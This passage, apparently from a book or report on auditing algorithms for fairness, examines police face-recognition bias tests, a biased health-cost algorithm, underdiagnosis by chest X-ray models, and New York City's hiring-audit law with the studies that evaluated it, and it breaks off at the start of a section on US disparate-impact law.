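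Police in the UK use a different kind of classifier to search for suspects. They submit a photo of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and software made by Cognitec compares it with photos taken of people in custody. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the closest matches above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million searchable custody photos.

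The government commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, which reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them in a set of about 180,000 custody photos divided equally among six combinations of ethnicity and sex.

When the database contained another photo of the volunteer and NPL set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. Here a false positive is a search that returns anyone above the threshold:

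| False positive rate | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a check by ethnicity alone would give a rate of 5.5% for black people and hide the difference between black women and black men. Nearly all of the gap between women (3.8%) and men (1.5%) comes from black women, but a check by sex alone would suggest a problem for women in general. Among Asian volunteers, the measured rate was higher for men, but not significantly.

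NPL did not correct for the number of tests. With a Bonferroni correction for its six main comparisons of false positive rates, the overall gap between men and women would no longer be significant. The gaps between black women and black men, and between white people and the other two ethnic groups, would still be significant by a wide margin.

News outlets reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for black women as for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate of 0.1% probably comes from a single search. The difference of nearly 10 percentage points is more reliable, but NPL tested only 60 black women, and several photos of the same face are not independent evidence. With a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, the rate for black women is somewhere between about 5% and 15%.

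A false positive harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted photo. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, but not always, so NPL also estimated who would be wrongly returned if the people police searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people under arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be about 1% of those searched for but 9% of the top false matches, while White men would be 69% of those searched for but 29% of the top false matches.

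The real figures will differ, because black women made up a sixth of the test database and are probably a much smaller share of the police one. The police database is also about 100 times as large, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. And the test photos were generally good, whereas police often search with poor ones.

### The threshold and the response

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced false positives in the test from 2.7% to 0.2% overall, and successful searches from 99.0% to 97.4%. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but only 92% of searches succeeded, and a new gap appeared between groups, with the software finding 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of black volunteers.

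Police chiefs had faced this choice a year before the results became public. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the chiefs received NPL's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

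That is a much larger fall than NPL's figures for successful searches would suggest. Some of the missing matches were presumably false, and others may have been real matches from poor photos. The percentages don't show how many were real, or therefore how much useful evidence the police lost. To find out, the police would have to follow up a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed.

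The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office's summary says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's test, that rate would mean a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. The summary says only that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

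The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because NPL also judged the old algorithm's gaps in false positives at 0.85 to be not significant. NPL counts a system as equitable if it finds no significant variation, so a smaller test would make the standard easier to meet, as with Tang and colleagues' certificates.

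The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that the ICO had not been told earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Essex Police paused its use of a related technology, live face recognition, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

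### The person who sees the result

The Home Office's main safeguard is human review. A trained operator and an investigator must both examine a potential match, and police must look for other evidence before acting. NPL tested only the software, so its results don't show how many false matches these reviewers catch or whether they catch them equally well for every group.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of a police inspection published in November 2026. The inspection reportedly found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and that others made too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted blurred photos or photos with several faces.

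An audit of the whole process would record each search, the candidates returned, the operator's decision and what the investigation later found. It could then compare how often innocent people from each group came under suspicion. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says police are not logging their use of these searches, so a person might never learn why they became a suspect. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches, but that is weak evidence of safety if nobody records which investigations began with a false match.

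## Audits in medicine

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used arrests to measure crime because nobody had a better record. Auditors in medicine sometimes have better evidence, since blood tests and other measurements show how ill patients are, regardless of the label the model was trained on. The best-known medical audit used such measurements to show that a widely used algorithm predicted the wrong outcome.

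### A cost score used to measure need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

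Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. They had the model's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later medical records, far more than ProPublica had for COMPAS. The sample covered 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

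The main test was a calibration check, but against patients' health instead of the model's own label:

E(H | R = r, A = black) = E(H | R = r, A = white)

If the score measures need equally well for both groups, black and white patients with the same score should have the same number of active chronic illnesses on average. But at the 97th percentile of the score, black patients had an average of 4.8 and white patients 3.8.

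Diagnoses depend on access to doctors, so a count of diagnosed illnesses could understate how ill black patients were. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

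The cause was the choice of label. The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, but black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat black patients.

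### Why the usual checks would have passed it

An auditor who compared the scores with the model's own label would have found almost nothing wrong, because the scores were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Other standard checks would have missed the problem too. The model did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would have changed no scores. Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. This would look like favourable treatment to an auditor who did not know how much sicker the Black patients were.

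More accurate cost predictions would not have helped either. Suppose each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year to treat in white patients and $1,600 in black patients, because black patients receive less care. A model that predicts cost perfectly would give the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four illnesses and a black patient with five. Its error rate would be zero for both groups, but black patients would still have to be sicker to qualify.

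### What a better label would change

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cutoff with a sicker black patient below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The share of black patients above the automatic cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This increase came from swapping patients by hand, using their recorded health in the year the score was meant to predict. No model would have had that information in advance. The figure is often misread; for example, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the increase.

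Obermeyer and colleagues tested new labels separately, by training three models on the same data. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Black patients in this group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
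| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of black patients, to 26.7%, which was still well short of 46.5%. The tradeoff was that the resulting group accounted for somewhat less of the total cost.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

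The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

This disparity is unusually easy to call unfair because it conflicts with the programme's own purpose, which is to help patients with complex health needs. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get in. A hospital that wanted only to save money could defend the cost label more easily, although Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs across the board. The audit compared black patients with white patients but did not examine intersectional subgroups, so it does not show whether the score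 treated black women, for example, worse than black men.

### X-rays wrongly read as healthy

In medical imaging, the most serious error is often telling a sick person that nothing is wrong. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues measured how often neural networks made this error in different groups. They trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays: 371,858 images from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), 223,648 from Stanford (CheXpert) and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained a network on all three together.

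Each network could label an X-ray "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. The underdiagnosis rate is

P(model reports "no finding" | the X-ray shows disease, A = a)

This is a false positive rate, because "positive" here means healthy.

In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women were underdiagnosed more often than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, black or on Medicaid. However, the smallest groups did not consistently have the highest rates.

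Only the Boston data recorded race and insurance, so the other collections could confirm the pattern only for sex and age. In the Stanford data, women and younger patients again fared worst, but in the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small samples may partly explain this, and note that the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying.

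They also argued that the gaps were not just noise. A network that simply did badly on some group would make more errors of both kinds, but the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis (healthy people reported as ill). The networks therefore seemed biased towards classifying these patients as healthy.

### Whether disease rates or bad labels explain the gaps

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that this pattern can arise without a biased model. They first pointed out that disease rates differ between groups. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. With such differences, a single threshold for everyone tends to produce different error rates across groups.

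Suppose a model reports "no finding" whenever an X-ray looks clear. Suppose also that, in both age groups, 60% of patients with clear-looking X-rays are healthy, compared with 5% of the other patients.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-looking X-rays | 200 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Patients with disease | 840 | 675 |
| Reported as healthy, of these | 80 (10%) | 200 (30%) |
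| Patients without disease | 160 | 325 |
| Reported as ill, of these | 40 (25%) | 25 (8%) |

Younger patients have three times the underdiagnosis rate and much less overdiagnosis, as in the X-ray study. Yet the model treats similar X-rays alike, and "no finding" is right 60% of the time in both groups. This is the inframarginality problem again. Something similar may have happened in the 2021 study, because among people told "no finding", women and younger patients were less likely than others to be ill.

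Second, a program had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and it made many mistakes. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which the program's "no finding" labels had an F1 score of 54.3% on the Boston data. An F1 score is 100% only if the program finds every healthy case and never labels a sick one healthy.

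If doctors also miss disease more often in some groups, the labels are biased as well as noisy. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that an unfair model could then look fair because it would repeat the doctors' mistakes, which are also in the test labels, while a fair model could look unfair because it would detect disease missing from those labels. But such a fair model would appear to overdiagnose the group whose disease doctors miss more often, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite. Differing disease rates therefore fit their results better than this particular labelling problem does.

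Later tests suggest that disease rates are part of the explanation. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used new test samples from the Boston and Stanford data in which racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, found that black patients in the Boston data were underdiagnosed more often than white patients at a fixed threshold. They found no significant racial difference in calibration error, or in how well the network ranked healthy X-rays above diseased ones.

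*CheXclusion*, an earlier paper by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), provides weak evidence to the contrary. It found that gaps in detecting particular diseases did not significantly correlate with each group's share of the disease burden. The evidence is weak because a group's share depends on how many of its members are in the data as well as on the disease rate within the group.

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already anticipated the argument about disease rates. They answered that a sick patient whom the model sends to the back of the queue is harmed whatever the statistical reason. They are right about the harm, which justifies reporting the gap but not calling the model biased. Their answer also doesn't help auditors decide what to fix, because that depends on the cause of the gap. If disease rates are the cause, a hospital could set a different threshold for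 each group, but if doctors have mislabelled one group's X-rays, someone has to relabel them.

Separate thresholds and retraining are both difficult remedies. Separate thresholds require the hospital to know each patient's group, and each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds. They may also reduce underdiagnosis only by increasing overdiagnosis. Retraining has also had disappointing results. Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods and found that those that equalised error rates did so by making the classifier worse for every group.

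### Foundation models compared with radiologists

Newer medical systems often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited CheXzero, which learned from the Boston X-rays and their accompanying reports, without disease labels. To test for pneumonia, a user has the model compare an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Such a model could in theory avoid some of the labelling bias described above, although doctors still wrote the reports.

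Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, or better. For fluid around the lungs, it ranked a diseased X-ray above a healthy one 93.8% of the time. But on all three conditions in the main comparison, its underdiagnosis rates differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. The gap between white men and black women was especially large.

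Comparing a model with human readers is valuable because a hospital choosing a model needs to know whether it would be less fair than current practice. But the evidence for the narrowest groups is weak. About 5% of the full Stanford collection shows black patients. If the 666 test images are similar, about 36 show black patients, about 18 show black women, and fewer still show black women with any one disease. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report p-values below 10⁻²⁰⁰. They probably treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the same images as independent observations, which can make almost any difference look significant. Radiologists also supplied the correct answers, so the test could not detect a bias that radiologists share.

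The same caution applies to their results on Spanish X-rays, where they tested 48 findings. The gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of them, and was largest, at 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The reported 95% interval for that gap runs from 22.5 to 26.0 points, but only 102 images showed multiple nodules. With about 50 of each sex, the interval should extend more than 10 points either way. The gap was also the largest of 48, so chance probably inflated it.

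In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. The 2021 study also found a higher rate among the younger women. Each Boston group had more than 25,000 images, so chance can't explain a gap that large, but different disease rates in the two groups might.

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, which was trained without labels, with a conventional network that was about equally accurate. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on the Boston test images, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on data from other hospitals. An audit at the hospital where a model was developed may therefore be a poor guide to which model will be fairer elsewhere. Adding a patient's demographic details to CheXzero's text prompt narrowed the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

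### Models that can infer race from an image

A study by Gichoya and colleagues, which Glocker and colleagues discuss, found that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans with high accuracy. Radiologists can't do this, and nobody knows exactly which features the networks use. According to *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, the networks can do this even with images so degraded that experts no longer recognise them as medical scans.

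Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero and three radiologists on 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race. The model distinguished black patients from others fairly well, ranking a random black patient above a random patient of another race 78% of the time, while the radiologists did barely better than guessing. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models trained to detect eye disease and skin conditions also encode information about patients' demographics.

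Deleting race from a patient's record does not stop an image model from using race, and nobody can rule out such use by looking at the images. If black patients in the training data have fewer recorded diagnoses, a network could learn the shortcut of lowering its estimate of disease whenever an X-ray appears to come from a black patient.

A model that *can* infer race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. In the usual test, researchers take a trained disease model and replace its last layer with a new one trained to predict race, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the new layer succeeds, the network contains information about race, but Glocker and colleagues explain that the original last layer may not use it. Suppose the network summarises each X-ray as two numbers, x and y, and the diagnosis depends on x + y, while race is related to x − y. A new layer can recover race by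 subtracting, although the original layer only adds. If the sum and the difference are unrelated, the model's diagnoses have nothing to do with race.

Using race would not automatically be unfair. Age and sex can improve a diagnosis when they are related to real differences in risk, just as sex can improve predictions of reoffending. The comparison with radiologists can't show that inferring race causes larger gaps, because it compares one main model with three people who differ from it in many other ways.

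More direct tests check whether the encoded information affects the predictions. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures whether unfairness rises and falls with how strongly a model encodes an attribute, first on chest X-rays and then on skin conditions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, likewise treat encoding and use as separate questions. An auditor who finds only that a model encodes race has reason to run such a test and still needs to measure error rates.

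### A diagnostic that fails without warning

Tests for reliance on a proxy can go wrong. KAISEN, an audit procedure that Roy and colleagues published in July 2026, includes a diagnostic meant to distinguish a model that relies on misleading proxies from one whose test labels are noisy. The auditor names the columns suspected to be proxies. The program then replaces the disadvantaged group's values in those columns with values typical of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change.

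The diagnostic identified the cause in all 144 artificial cases when it was given the right columns. Roy and colleagues then gave it unrelated columns in 48 cases where the model relied on a proxy, and it missed the proxy in all of them. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. The output included no warning that the columns were wrong.

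The experiment shows that a clean result from such a test is only as reliable as the choice of columns, so the auditor should justify that choice with medical knowledge and list the columns beside the result. Because all the data were synthetic, the experiment provides no evidence about patients or about how often real audits fail in this way.

### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends that manufacturers report how a device performs in relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding, so it does not oblige manufacturers to publish results for every group.

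The EU's AI Act classes many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups it will be used on. This requirement is not yet in force, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month.

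Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want regulators to check models for underdiagnosis before approving them, especially models used to decide which patients a doctor sees first. This would be sensible, provided the results cover combinations of attributes and include sample sizes.

Subgroup results would not have revealed the cost algorithm's bias if the manufacturer had measured its performance against cost. Medical device rules might not have covered the algorithm, since it allocated nurses' time and did not diagnose anyone. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every audit of a consequential system state who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. Asking why cost represented medical need would have led auditors of the algorithm directly to the difference between what patients cost and how ill they were.

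## Audits of hiring tools and what the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial products. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023.

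### What New York requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or rank people who have applied for a job or promotion, but only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that condition narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Software meets it only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight will therefore usually need no audit.

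The auditor calculates selection rates for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for all 14 combinations of the two. Including the combinations is a strength, but the law leaves out age and disability, so an audit could not find a problem like the one affecting younger women in the loan example. The required audit also doesn't measure whether the software picks people who do the job well, so the auditor can't tell whether the software rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than from another.

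The law sets no pass mark either. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers don't have to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

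These rows come from an example in the city's rule:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The ratio for black men narrowly passes here. The ratios in the city's separate tables for race and sex are higher, at 0.84 for black applicants and 0.98 for women.

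Because the rule uses a ratio, equal gaps in selection rates can produce different results. If an employer selects 20% of one group and 10% of another, the ratio is 0.5. If it selects 95% and 85%, the gap is still 10 percentage points but the ratio is 0.89. The ratio can also be close to 1 even when rejection rates differ greatly. Selecting 98% of one group and 90% of another gives a ratio of 0.92, although the second group's rejection rate is five times as high.

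A small group can easily fail the rule by chance. The 17 Native American women in the table have a ratio of 0.79, but selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. Even if their true selection rate were the same as white men's, a sample of 17 would fail about a quarter of the time.

Comparing every group with the most selected one makes this worse. In another of the city's examples, an employer scores 168 applicants in 14 combined groups of only 4 to 20 members each, and ten of the groups have ratios below 0.8. Even if every applicant had a 50% chance of a high score, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one group reached 75%. Any group with a rate of 50% would then have a ratio of 0.67 or lower.

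The rule doesn't require auditors to report confidence intervals or test whether a low ratio is statistically significant. It lets them omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, however many people the group contains. An auditor with 10,000 applicants could omit the ratio for a group of 199, which is large enough for a useful estimate. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

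For software that gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, even if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20.

### What employers have published

Few employers have posted audits. Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 267 employers. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants, or about 5% and 4%. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its software falls under the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

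The published audits may also be more favourable than the unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise a company to risk a fine instead of publishing evidence that applicants could use to sue it.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every published audit and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because an audit in the city's format has about 20 ratios that could fall below that level. If each independently had a 4% chance of doing so, about 56% of audits would include at least one.

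Many of the audits lacked basic information. In 83% of them, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Here x is the number of people whose group is unknown. The lower limit is the selection rate if they all belong to the group in question and the software rejected them all, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. In the city's example, 250 people are missing from the tables, so the selection rate for Native American women could be anywhere from 3% to 96%. Across the published audits that reported how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

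Some audits included no real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit could not show how the software treats people.

### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaints line, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

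The department's commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The low number is poor evidence of compliance if most complaints go to the wrong place, and applicants may not know that software rejected them. She also said that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no extra money to enforce the law.

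Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But the department declined to look for violations before someone complains or to find out why there are so few complaints. Stricter reviews of published audits will do little about employers that never publish one.

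### A vendor that passed overall but failed in particular jobs

Even a careful audit can miss a problem if it combines data from different jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applications all went through software from one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022.

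Applicants played online games intended to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each position, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The classifier recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and 58% of applicants for an average position did. Employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

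Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The ratio of the black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor's audits had also combined positions and found no measurable bias, according to HR Dive.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions. They found it against black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, which received 26% of all applications from black people, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%, which received 15% of all applications from Asian people. Recommending both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group in each of these positions would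 have moved about 40,800 more of their applications forward.

The problem was more common in some kinds of work than in others:

| Type of work | Positions tested for black applicants | Overall impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Office support | 41 | 0.83 | 7.3% |
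| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% |

All five types of work pass the four-fifths rule overall, even though some of the positions within them fail it.

When applicants were grouped by sex alone, fewer than 1% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women. When they were grouped by both race and sex, 44% of black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against black women, and the equivalent figure for black men was 35%. Part of the increase over the 26% for black applicants as a whole may come from comparing each group with whichever of many small groups had the highest selection rate.

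About 60% of applicants in the study did not report their race, and those who did may differ from the rest. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. Bommasani and colleagues had no information about how well applicants would have done the jobs. The disparities they found could therefore justify an investigation under US law as it stood, but do not establish that any employer broke the law.

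They also found that the same people tended to be unsuccessful wherever they applied. Among people who applied for four positions, the software recommended 10% for none of them, more than would be expected if each decision had been independent. This may be partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent invented CVs to 108 large companies, and the companies' rejections looked independent. But the researchers had made those CVs equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would face repeated rejection even if every employer used different software. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

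### How pooling hides a gap

Combining results from different jobs can hide a gap if the software favours a group for one job and disadvantages it for another, because the differences cancel out. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, gives the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs.

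A gap can also disappear when the same group does worse in both jobs, as in this invented example:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 500 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 536 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.89 |

The selection rate for Black applicants fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs but passes when the jobs are pooled, because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which is easier to get. Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any individual job, if one group applies mainly for jobs with low selection rates.

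New York lets auditors pool records from different employers and types of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own records or has never used the software. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Under federal guidelines, the analysis covers one job at a time. Auditors should also analyse jobs separately, and combine them only when the software, cutoff and type of work are similar.

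Auditing each position separately leaves fewer people in each group, so many positions will have too few applicants to test. For those positions, the auditor can compare groups within each position and then average the gaps, which combines the results without mixing applicants for different positions. In the invented example, the gaps are 20 and 12 percentage points, so any average of the two would reveal the problem. Gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out in an average, so the report should list the separate results too.

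### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of such systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

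Article 10 is broader than New York's law in that it isn't limited to race and sex, but it sets no measure or threshold and doesn't require companies to publish selection rates. As passed in 2024, it lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data would not be enough. That could help with the missing information that weakens many of New York's audits.

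After the July 2026 postponement, these duties will apply from December 2027 for hiring software and from August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The European standards bodies are preparing a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, which should give developers more detail. If the European Commission formally recognises the finished standard, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Until then, a vendor can't use the draft to prove compliance.

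### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

Under US employment law, a practice can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. If a test excludes one group much more often than another, the employer has to show that the test is relevant to the job. Even then, the employer can lose if another method would serve the same purpose with less harm. This is called disparate-impact liability, and it is the main reason impact ratios matter in American courts.

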